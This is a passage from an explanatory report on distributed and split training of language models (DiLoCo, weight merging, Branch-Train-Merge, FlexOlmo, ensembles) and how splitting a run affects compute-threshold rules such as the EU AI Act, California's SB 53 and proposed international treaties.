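The team concludes that split pretraining does not harm post-training. That is fair overall, but the individual scores are noisy. The two split models differ by almost seven points in mathematics, so their lead over the data-parallel model there may be largely luck. The difference in programming is one problem out of 164. The lower knowledge score is harder to dismiss because both split models had it, but a comparison with only one data-parallel model cannot show whether it is a real weakness.

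Post-training probably does not fix a model that split training has made worse. The Google team cites an experiment by Acker and colleagues (2025) in which their version of DiLoCo did worse than data-parallel training during pretraining, and post-training did not close the gap.

Judging by its chat version, Covenant-72B also responded normally to post-training. After 14.8 billion tokens of fine-tuning, it scored 64.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 45.5 for K2's chat model and 40.7 for LLaMA-2-70B's. On GSM8K it scored 63.9, between LLaMA's 52.2 and K2's 79.0. The three developers used different fine-tuning data, which could explain differences in either direction.

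Reinforcement learning, often the last stage of training, is easier to spread across sites. Most of the machines only write answers for the model to learn from, and they can use a copy of the model that is two to five updates old, so they can keep working while the next update is being sent. There is still only one current set of weights, so the sites do not train diverging versions of the model, though the answers may differ slightly from what the current model would write. Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, collecting answers from more than 800 nodes. The machines writing answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. This shows that the method works, but there is very little evidence of how much the delay affects performance. Epoch AI's review of the field mentions no comparison with an equal-compute run that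 used only up-to-date answers, and Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

### How far these runs are from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pretraining runs conducted over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within that range. Epoch AI also estimated that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the newest models have used several thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

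The compute used in split runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, faster than that of the largest centralized runs but from a much lower base. Epoch AI calculates that split runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that open projects can gather enough computers to do so this decade. The runs used to compare quality at equal compute are smaller still. Google's largest full-length comparison used about a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's compute, which is less than a ten-thousandth of what the largest models use.

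## What if the parts are trained separately and combined only at the end?

The parallel runs described so far combined their sites' work many times during training, but a developer could instead train a model separately at each site and combine the models only at the end. Averaging their weights fails completely unless the models first trained together, and even then it can lose much of what they learned separately. Keeping the models separate and using them together works better. Groups of specialist models have beaten a single model with the same training compute, but they usually take more compute to run.

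### Why averaging can destroy a model

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input x by two hidden weights, replace negative results with zero, multiply what remains by two output weights, and add the two products. If the hidden weights are 1 and −1 and the output weights are also 1 and −1, the network returns x. Changing the sign of all four weights only swaps the two hidden units, so the network still returns x. But if the weights of these two networks are averaged, they are all zero, and the resulting network returns 0 for every input.

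Layers in a language model have thousands of units, and nothing makes two independent runs arrange them in the same order. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of two small language models trained from different random starts. The merged model averaged 35% across three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 33% and single models of the study's default size scored about 58%.

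In *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022), averaging separately trained models worked only when they had shared some training as well as the same random starting weights. When eight models shared only their starting weights and each trained on a different kind of text, the averaged model had a perplexity in the thousands, compared with about 20 for an ordinary model of that size.

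### Linear mode connectivity

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) introduced a way to test whether two models have shared enough training. The researcher trains a network for some number of steps, makes two copies, and finishes training them on the same data in different random orders. This gives weights W₁ and W₂. The researcher then measures the error of the networks on the straight line between them:

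W(a) = (1 − a) × W₁ + a × W₂, with a between 0 and 1

The average of the two models is the midpoint, a = 0.5. If the error rises along the line, an error barrier separates the models, and their average is worse than they are. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected and the developer can safely average them. According to *Model Merging* (2026), standard image models reach this stage early in training. After that, the random order of the data doesn't determine which connected region the model ends up in.

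The language models in the Branch-Train-Merge experiments needed much more shared training. Averaging the models worked best when about 60% to 70% of the compute went into training before the split. On unfamiliar kinds of text, the 125-million-parameter models needed about 60%, and the 350-million-parameter models about 40%. These models had a harder task than the image models, because after the split each trained on a different kind of text.

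### Interference

Even connected models can get in each other's way. Horoi and colleagues describe the common form of merging, called task arithmetic, as

merged weights = θ₀ + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₖ)

Here θ₀ is the shared starting model, τᵢ is the change to it from training model i, and λ is a scaling factor. Setting λ to 1/k gives the plain average. For small changes, a quadratic formula approximates the merged model's loss. It contains a term λ² × τᵢᵀHτⱼ for every pair of models, where H describes the curvature of the loss. These terms measure how the two models' changes interact. Training could not teach the models to avoid harmful interactions, because each model trained without the others' changes.

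Two models form one pair, and eight form 28. Each term also grows with the size of both changes, so longer separate training makes it larger. A smaller λ reduces the interference but keeps less of what each model learned. In a plain average of eight models, a change present in only one model shrinks to an eighth of its size. Horoi and colleagues cite several studies in which interference grew with the number of models and the length of their separate training, and note that merged models often do worse than each specialist at its own task.

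### How much of the training was separate?

A large shared start makes merging easier, but it also leaves less of the training to split. Suppose a developer spends a share s of the total compute on the shared start and divides the rest equally among k models. Each final model has then received s + (1 − s)/k of the total. If all parts use the same kind of data, keeping one model and discarding the others gives a compute penalty of about

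1 / [s + (1 − s)/k]

With eight models and half the compute in the shared start, the total compute is 1.8 times what goes into each model. If 95% goes into the shared start, the ratio is only 1.05, so a merged model could almost match a single run even if merging added nothing. Results therefore mean little without the size of the shared start. The shared start is itself a single run, which has to be trained on one cluster or by one of the methods in earlier sections.

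### Branch-Train-Merge

Li and colleagues trained one model on eight kinds of text, such as web pages and court opinions, then made eight copies, called experts, and trained each further on one kind. In the main experiments, half of the training steps came before the copying. The baseline was a single model the size of one expert, trained on all eight kinds of text with the same total number of steps and chips. The table gives perplexities (lower is better) for models with 1.3 billion parameters.

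| Training and combination | The eight training domains | Eight new domains |
|---|---|---|
| One model on all the text | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Experts used as an ensemble | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Experts without a shared start, used as an ensemble | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| Experts merged by equal averaging | 18.0 | 19.5 |
| Models trained on random portions, used as an ensemble | 17.4 | 20.4 |

The ensemble of experts beat the single model even on kinds of text that no expert had trained on. Under the power law from Charles and colleagues, the single model would have needed roughly 2 to 2.4 times as much training compute to match the ensemble. But the ensemble has 10.4 billion parameters, and running all eight experts takes about eight times as much compute per token as running the single model.

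Under the same power law, merging the experts into one model with equal weights gave a compute penalty of about 1.5 on the new domains and 6 on the training domains. A developer who stopped after the shared half of training, with a properly finished learning-rate schedule, would have had a penalty of about 2. On the training domains, merging was therefore worse than skipping the separate training.

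A weighted average did much better, with a perplexity of 13.4 on the training domains. However, Li and colleagues calculated new weights for each domain from a sample of its text, so they were using a different merged model for each domain. Choosing the most suitable expert each time gave 13.8, which also beats the single model's 14.2. That expert had received only 56% of the single model's compute, but a good part of that went into training on the right kind of text. Much of the gain on the training domains therefore comes from specialisation.

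The models trained on random portions of the data are the closest match to the split efforts in earlier sections, and they did worse than the single model even as an ensemble. Li and colleagues suggest that these models make similar mistakes, which could explain why combining them helped little, but not why the result was so bad. Averaging probabilities cannot raise the loss above the members' average, so the members must have been weak. With 56% of the compute, one would expect a loss about 3% higher than the single model's, but the ensemble's was nearly 8% higher on the training domains. Some of the difference may be because the random portions came from pooled text, while the baseline balanced the eight domains. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about ensembles of generalists.

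A larger test trained 64 experts with 350 million parameters each, in four rounds. The first-round experts started from a shared model, whose training took 75% of their compute, and later experts started from weighted averages of earlier ones. Together the experts took 2,565 GPU-hours and performed about as well as a single 1.3-billion-parameter model that took 6,144. This is a 2.4-fold saving in GPU time. The saving in FLOP is probably smaller, because separate training loses less time to communication and ran up to a third more steps per hour in the first experiments. The test also compared models of different sizes.

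### Clusters and mixtures of experts

Branch-Train-Merge needs labels that show where each text came from. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, removed this requirement by sorting documents automatically into 2 to 128 equally large clusters according to the words they contain. They trained one expert per cluster, starting from OPT, a family of open models from Meta. When the ensemble is in use, the text so far determines each expert's weight:

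weight of expert j ∝ exp(−distanceⱼ² / T)

Here distanceⱼ is how far the text is from the centre of cluster j, and T controls how strongly the weighting favours the nearest clusters. Using only the two or four nearest experts worked about as well as using all of them.

With the same number of tokens and FLOP after the shared start, the experts always reached a lower perplexity than a single model the size of one expert. The best number of clusters rose with the amount of training. In the most striking comparison, a group of 1.3-billion-parameter experts, four of them active at a time, matched a 6.7-billion-parameter model using 29% of its training FLOP. These FLOP counts exclude the original training of OPT. Part of the saving may also come from model size, since training the smaller model takes about a fifth as much compute per token. Random clusters did much worse than meaningful ones,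 so here too the gain depended on specialisation.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines separately trained experts into one mixture-of-experts model. It places their feed-forward blocks side by side in each layer, then trains the whole model so that it learns which expert to use for each token. This resembles upcycling, except that the experts already differ. The result is a single model that developers can fine-tune as usual, but the last stage of training is no longer separate.

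### FlexOlmo

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids the joint training stage so that organisations can contribute to a model without sharing their data. It starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Each data owner then trains an expert on 50 billion tokens.

To keep the experts compatible, each owner trains a small mixture of experts with two feed-forward blocks per layer, both copied from the public model. One copy and all the attention layers stay frozen. The owner trains only the other copy and the list of numbers the router uses to select it. Since every expert was trained alongside the same frozen parts, the developer can combine them into one model without further training. An optional step then tunes the router on public text that resembles the owners' data.

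The controlled comparison used the public model and three experts, for mathematics, code and educational text, so the shared initial training accounted for over 80% of all training tokens. The baseline was an ordinary mixture of experts that started from the same public model and trained on all the data together. The table shows scores on some of the tests, but the average covers all eight groups.

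| Model | General multiple-choice tests | MMLU | Mathematics | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 68.4 | 57.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 63.8 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Code expert alone | 38.7 | 30.0 | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Equal average of weights | 70.6 | 54.7 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-Merge ensemble | 69.0 | 59.6 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
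| FlexOlmo | 71.0 | 59.9 | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same FLOP | 68.0 | 57.8 | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the FLOP | 73.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

The specialists (trained here without the frozen parts) became better at their own subjects but lost general skills. The code expert's score on MMLU fell from 57 to 30, close to random guessing. Averaging the weights restored most of the general ability but lost most of the mathematical ability. FlexOlmo kept both, but without the coordination between experts, its average score fell to 38.8, almost four points below that of the mathematics expert alone.

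FlexOlmo's 1.5-point lead over joint training at equal FLOP came mostly from general tests, while joint training was better at programming. The lead is also small. Doubling the FLOP of joint training raised its average by 5.2 points, so a 1.5-point gain would take about 1.2 times as much further training. The comparison also used only 100 questions per subtask. The baseline may have been weak too, because a mixture of experts that starts from a dense model takes time to recover, as the upcycling experiments showed.

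A test with a stronger starting model avoids that problem. Shi and colleagues started from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, that had trained on 4 trillion tokens. They then trained the public expert and two others, for mathematics and code, on 50 billion more tokens each. The combined model, FlexOlmo, averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for the released OLMo 2, a dense model that had used the same training compute from the same checkpoint. FlexOlmo scored 8.4 points higher in mathematics, 5.6 higher in programming and 1.5 higher on MMLU, but the same on the general multiple-choice tests. It also used 2.5 times as much compute to run. Because about 96% of the tokens were in the shared start, the experiment shows that separate training can add specialist skills at the end of a run, but it provides little evidence about splitting the whole run.

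### Merging checkpoints of one run

Developers also use "merging" for something quite different, which is averaging several checkpoints from a single run. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) studies this during pretraining, and *Extra-Merge* (2026) writes the average of n checkpoints, saved τ steps apart, as

θ_avg = (1/n) × (θₜ + θₜ₋τ + … + θₜ₋₍ₙ₋₁₎τ)

Averaging checkpoints cancels some of the fluctuation that a high learning rate causes. In tests on GPT-2 Small, *Extra-Merge* found that weighting checkpoints equally gave a lower and steadier validation loss than favouring recent ones.

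This kind of merging adds no compute from separate training runs, because the last checkpoint already contains all the training that went into the earlier ones. Averaging the checkpoints only smooths the result. Its success therefore does not show that merging ten models from ten sites would match one large run.

Training several models from a shared checkpoint on the same kind of data is closer to a split effort. Kim and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Each copy went through the text four times in a different order. One copy averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests. A model made by averaging four copies' weights scored 41.0%, slightly more than the same copies used as an ensemble.

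Together, the four copies processed 64 billion tokens. A single run on 73 billion distinct tokens scored 39.2%. The merged model therefore scored higher with somewhat less compute after the shared start, but the single run used a batch eight times larger. In a shorter test, reducing the batch to the smaller size raised the score by 3.9 points, more than the merged model's lead. The result shows that averaging can help after a short period of separate training, but not that it beats a well-tuned single run. The shared start was again by far the largest part of the total compute.

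### What ensembles gain

An ensemble avoids the problems of averaging weights because each model stays intact. It gains when its members make different errors. Suppose every prediction is the truth plus an error that all members share and a random error of its own. Averaging K predictions leaves the shared error unchanged but divides the variance of the random error by K. The loss should then fall roughly as

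L(K) ≈ L∞ + c/K

where L∞ is the loss of an endlessly large ensemble and c is the part that averaging can remove. Kim and colleagues found nearly this pattern in language models.

The researchers were interested in a future with plenty of compute but too little text, so they trained on only 200 million tokens, repeated many times. A compute-optimal model with 300 million parameters would train on 30 times as many tokens. Their best single model of that size reached a loss of 3.57. Larger models did better, but the curve fitted to their losses levelled off at 3.43. Ensembles of 300-million-parameter models levelled off at 3.34 as more members were added, and three members were enough to beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

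Most of these comparisons do not hold training compute equal, but the published settings allow a rough calculation. Two models with 300 million parameters, each trained on 16 passes over the data, together take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the formula above gives their ensemble a loss of about 3.46. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on eight passes, takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its fitted curve gives a loss of about 3.47. The two approaches perform about equally at this budget. With more compute, the ensemble does better, because making the single model larger barely lowers its loss when there is so little text to train on.

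Kim and colleagues explain the benefit of independent training with an existing theory. When several features of the data could each support a good prediction, a single model tends to learn one and neglect the others, while independently trained models happen to learn different ones. Consistent with this, the members of the best large ensembles trained for more passes with less regularisation, so each overfitted more than a good single model would. Training the members this way lowered the limit from 3.34 to 3.27.

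Running K models together takes K times as much compute and memory as running one. Distillation can remove this overhead by training a single student model on text the ensemble generates. In one study, an ensemble of eight models had a loss of 3.32, and a student the size of one member reached 3.36. But training the ensemble, generating the text and training the student took roughly 27 times the compute of an ordinary 300-million-parameter run in the same study. That can be worthwhile when text is scarce, but it does not offer a way to match a single run at equal compute.

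### Why abundant data change the result

When there is enough text, a single run can use more compute to train on new text instead of repeating old text. Splitting the compute then makes each model worse, with a loss about 12% higher for ten equal parts, and combining the models has to make up for that before the ensemble can beat the single run.

Averaging also has less random error to remove when a model sees each text about once, because such a model hardly overfits. More of its remaining error comes from being too small and having trained too little. Those limits apply equally to every member of the ensemble, and averaging cannot remove them. Even in the scarce-data experiments, an infinitely large ensemble of 150-million-parameter models was predicted to do worse than the best single model. Kim and colleagues also mention theoretical work in which ensembles do not beat larger models.

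The exception could become more relevant. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Their extrapolations suggest that ensembles would keep their advantage with more text, but the largest dataset they tested had only 1.6 billion tokens, and they assumed unlimited compute.

### One combination or many?

When the goal is one general model, synchronising repeatedly recovers much more of the separate work than combining only at the end. At 1.3 billion parameters, DiLoCo with eight replicas started from random weights and had a loss 1.3% higher than data-parallel training. The equally weighted average of eight Branch-Train-Merge experts of the same size had a loss 9% higher than its baseline on the training domains and 2% higher on new ones, despite spending half of its compute on a shared starting model.

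The experts had trained on different kinds of text, which accounts for some of the gap. But Douillard and colleagues found that giving each DiLoCo replica its own topic made almost no difference. Frequent averaging returns all the replicas to the same weights before any has moved far, so they stay compatible enough to combine without large interference.

Longer intervals gradually weaken this protection. Horoi and colleagues tested this with eight replicas of a 178-million-parameter model. Lengthening the interval from 30 steps to 60 raised the loss by 0.007, from 60 to 120 by another 0.019, and from 120 to 240 by another 0.032. The whole run lasted about 6,800 steps, so even the longest interval allowed 28 combinations. Combining the replicas only once, at the end, would require almost five more doublings of the interval, and without any shared training the averaged model would probably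 fail altogether.

Better merging methods close only part of the gap with data-parallel training. Horoi and colleagues tried five of them in a version of DiLoCo without momentum, where plain averaging gave a loss of 2.990 and data-parallel training 2.881. TIES and DARE, which discard some of each model's changes to reduce conflicts, did no better than plain averaging. The best method, later the basis of IsoLoCo, reached 2.929, closing just over half the gap. In these tests, the replicas were merged every 30 steps, when they had hardly diverged.

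A developer can also branch the training in a few rounds. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) trained experts for different languages and found that branching by language family over several rounds worked better than branching in a single round.

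## How much does splitting gain against a compute threshold?

Splitting gets a developer past a compute threshold only if the rule applies to each part separately. If it does, and each of k parts uses the full T FLOP that the rule allows, the result is as good as a single run of kT/p FLOP, where p is the compute penalty. For ten sites that synchronise rarely, that is about six times the threshold. The European Union's rule counts nearly all the compute behind a model, so most kinds of splitting gain nothing under the rule as written. Adding up the compute is harder under a treaty, because inspectors have to work from separate clusters of chips.

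### Where the thresholds lie

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model above it counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, shows otherwise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to apply the rule. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

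Compute alone does not determine whether the rules apply. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer who stayed below the threshold by splitting could therefore still come under the rules if the resulting model met that standard.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, the amendments adopted that July did not change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may change. Bertuzzi (2026), writing for the news service MLex in April, expected tens of models to pass it within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to updating it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary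 legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. At the training speed that Epoch AI estimated for one of the largest data centres in late 2025, a run would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine hours.

California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models above that threshold, with penalties of up to $1 million, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required reporting above the same threshold, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

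Treaty proposals would ban training above a limit instead of attaching duties to it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures.

| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring of all but small clusters |
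| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁸ |

The compute limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Covenant-72B used about half the compute that the lowest limit allows. Two proposals also cover changes to a finished model. Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however much compute it uses.

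Limiting a computing site's speed helps enforce a limit on total training compute. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, an unlicensed site would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so it could not quickly reach the range where Miotti and colleagues would require a licence. Several such sites working together would get there sooner unless the speed limit applied to their combined speed.

### What a cumulative count covers

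The EU threshold applies to the cumulative compute behind a model. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run through all later development by the same provider, even after release. Ten sessions of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore count as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however long the pauses between them. A provider who expects to stay below the threshold still has to track the total in case later training takes the model past it.

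Providers generally have to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, wherever it takes place. If a developer averages or merges the weights of several models, the training of all of them counts. If a new model starts from an old one's weights, the old model's training counts too. These provisions cover DiLoCo, merging, model growth and upcycling. The count also includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards.

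Distillation is a partial exception, because only the student's own training counts toward the threshold. If the teacher and student are the same size and train on the same number of tokens, the teacher's uncounted training makes up about 43% of the total compute. A distilled model can therefore be somewhat better than an ordinary model with the same official compute count.

The Commission's instructions for counting do not mention ensembles, so it is unclear whether ten models that always answer together would count as one model or as ten.

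The rule is also less certain when different companies train the same model in turn. The second company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the cut-off is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

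Suppose one company uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an independent company adds 2.7 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.17 × 10²⁵. The second company has used only 30% of the original amount, so under this test it would not become the provider. However, the test is only indicative, and training that someone else carries out on the first provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. A company therefore could not reduce its counted compute by dividing its run among contractors.

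The next table compares the EU approach with a simpler rule that limits each training run separately.

| Way of splitting | Cumulative count for the final model | Limit on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Successive sessions | Covers it | Misses it if each session counts as a new run |
| New data, model growth or upcycling between stages | Covers it | Misses it if each stage counts as a new run |
| Parallel training with rare synchronisation | Covers it | Covers it if all the sites count as one run |
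| Separate training followed by merging | Covers it | Misses it |
| Ensemble | Unclear | Misses it |
| Distillation | Omits the teacher's training | Misses it |
| Further training by an independent company | Counts the compute, but may leave nobody with the duties | Misses it |

A limit on each cluster would miss all of these if the parts used different clusters.

The EU can use a cumulative count because providers estimate their own compute and risk fines if they break the rules. Rival states would want to check each other's claims, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how they might. Inspectors would first locate the chips. Each data centre would then keep a record of what its chips did, and inspectors would verify enough of it to show that the unverified chip time could not have produced a prohibited run. Adding up the unverified time across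 sites would prevent several sites from each passing alone while contributing to one large run. The paper recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training allows many data centres to work together as if they were one.

### What k parts are worth

Suppose a rule allows up to T FLOP for each part, and a developer trains k parts with T each. The total is kT, and dividing it by the compute penalty p gives the size of the single run that would do as well:

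equivalent single run = kT / p

If the penalty p is 1, the developer gets the full benefit of all k parts, and if p is k, the result is only as good as one part alone. If p = kᵃ, the equivalent single run is k^(1−a) × T, so adding parts helps as long as a is below 1.

The table applies this to three cases from earlier sections. For rare synchronisation it uses p = k^0.2, which is close to Epoch AI's extrapolation.

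| How the developer combines the parts | Penalty | 10 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive sessions with exact resumption | 1 | 10T | 100T |
| Parallel training with rare synchronisation | k^0.2 | 6.3T | 40T |
| No combination, keeping the best model | k | T | T |

If each part is limited to 10²⁴ FLOP, ten sites that rarely synchronise would match a single run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount Meta used for Llama 3 70B. A hundred such sites would match a run of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Rahman gives for Llama 3.1 405B.

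Exact resumption gains the most and is the simplest method. Its main drawback is that ten sessions on one cluster take ten times as long as one. A rule that counted each session separately would therefore do almost nothing to stop a developer who is willing to wait, so any workable threshold has to add the sessions' compute together.

The last row assumes that the parts are interchangeable. Groups of specialist models can do better than this.

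The middle row depends heavily on the exponent a:

| Exponent a | Penalty for 10 parts | Worth of 10 parts | Penalty for 100 parts | Worth of 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 7.9T | 1.6 | 63T |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 6.3T | 2.5 | 40T |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 5.0T | 4.0 | 25T |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2T | 10 | 10T |

Splitting a run into ten parts gains between about three and eight times the threshold, depending on the training method. With 100 parts, the range is ten to 63 times, so the choice of method matters much more. The best optimisers tested with 64 and 96 replicas had penalties equivalent to an exponent of a little under 0.2, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary DiLoCo with 64 replicas.

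With ordinary DiLoCo, adding parts may eventually reduce the gain. At the penalties measured for 512 million parameters, 16 parts are worth 8T, 32 parts about 9T and 64 parts about 8T. In practice, the gain might not start to fall until there are more parts than this, because each new part adds its own T of compute, whereas the experiments divided a fixed amount among more and more replicas. The added compute allows a larger model and larger batches, both of which seem to lower the penalty. Longer synchronisation intervals would raise it.

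Model size can matter as much as the number of sites. If each site can only hold a model a tenth of the best size, that alone brings a penalty factor of about 5. Assuming the two penalties multiply, ten rarely synchronising parts are worth only about 1.2T, so splitting gains little.

To keep models below the equivalent of C FLOP when developers might combine k parts, a regulator has to limit each part to C × p/k. With a = 0.2, that is about a sixth of C for ten parts and a fortieth for 100. But low limits also affect many more developers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that lower thresholds are harder to enforce because more people have enough compute to break them and the facilities involved are smaller.

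### Penalties as months of delay

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If this algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of r each year, a developer with a fixed amount of compute makes up for a penalty p after

months = 12 × ln p / ln r

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. The table shows both ends of that range and a value in between. The penalties of 1.5 and 6 are Epoch AI's figures for eight and 10,000 sites respectively, and the penalty of 2.4 was measured for 96 replicas with the best optimisers.

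| Penalty | Delay at 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.4 months | 2.1 months | 1.2 months |
| 2.4 | 9.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 6 | 20 months | 9 months | 5 months |

Even a sixfold penalty would therefore delay a split effort by less than two years, and possibly by only a few months. The range is wide mainly because researchers disagree about the speed of progress. The calculation assumes that new methods help split training as much as single runs. Some might not, for example if they need frequent communication between chips.

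A treaty could lengthen these delays by restricting research. Barnett considers such restrictions necessary for any restraint that lasts longer than a few months. If they slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, a penalty of 1.5 would cause a delay of one year, and a penalty of 6 would cause a delay of nearly four and a half years.

By the same formula, ten rarely synchronising parts, worth 6.3T, gain as much against a fixed threshold as 5 to 20 months of algorithmic progress. A hundred parts, worth 40T, gain as much as 11 to 40 months. The two effects multiply, so after a year of threefold progress, ten parts would do what about 19T does in a single run today. A cumulative count stops the gain from splitting but not the gain from better algorithms, so the threshold would still have to fall over time to cover the same capabilities. Barnett rates advances in distributed training as difficult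 to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

### Who could assemble the parts?

The formula assumes that the developer can obtain k parts. Splitting does not reduce the compute that a given model needs, and rare synchronisation increases it. With a = 0.2, for example, a model worth 10T takes about 18T of actual compute. Kryś and colleagues likewise write that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute without reducing the amount they need. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain relevant.

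They are still concerned about "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run into smaller workloads so that none reaches the threshold. They consider this much more feasible than before, but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Cloud companies would have to share information to notice that one customer was using several of them.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute regulation, think such fears are overstated. They told Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, that only about a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity to train frontier models, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of compute. On this view, a regulator should add up the compute each owner or customer controls, however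 many buildings it is spread across.

This argument is much stronger for thresholds near the frontier, such as 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, than for 10²⁴. In December 2025, the largest volunteer network that Epoch AI found was training at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. After the penalty, that training would be equivalent to somewhat less than 10²⁴ FLOP, but a ban at 10²⁴ would clearly have to cover more than just a dozen companies.

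To estimate how far such networks could grow, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pool computers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a penalty of 6, the run would be equivalent to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the lowest treaty limit but well below the EU threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's speed does not translate directly to AI training, which is a very different kind of calculation.

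In its more optimistic comparison, Epoch AI estimates that a training network with as much investment as Bitcoin could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier model at the time of writing. It concludes that volunteer networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but does not expect them to catch up with the largest companies this decade. It adds that such networks limit which models a government can regulate if enforcement depends on finding large data centres.

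Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, and it could also help developers combine separately trained parts. Transformer notes that companies may rely less on huge sites and fast connections between them as reinforcement learning becomes more important. A threshold that counted only pretraining would miss reinforcement learning compute, whereas the EU's cumulative count includes it.

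States differ from companies and volunteers because they may already own plenty of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that the most serious violations would come from well-resourced governments. A penalty of 1.5 or 2 might be acceptable to such governments, and the report concludes that inspectors may need to monitor even relatively small data centres. Rahman's simulation suggests that training distributed over many small sites would be roughly 15% to 80% as efficient as training on a single cluster, a penalty of about 1.3 to 7, though the simulation extrapolates well beyond any tested scale.

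Barnett suggests several responses if distributed training improves enough to undermine a treaty. Governments could lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, which would reduce what each unmonitored cluster could contribute. They could also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would raise the penalty because clusters with little memory have to train models that are too small for their compute. Finally, the regime Barnett analyses would restrict research on distributed training, to keep the penalty from falling further. Lower size limits would make inspections more intrusive, and research restrictions would be hard to verify.
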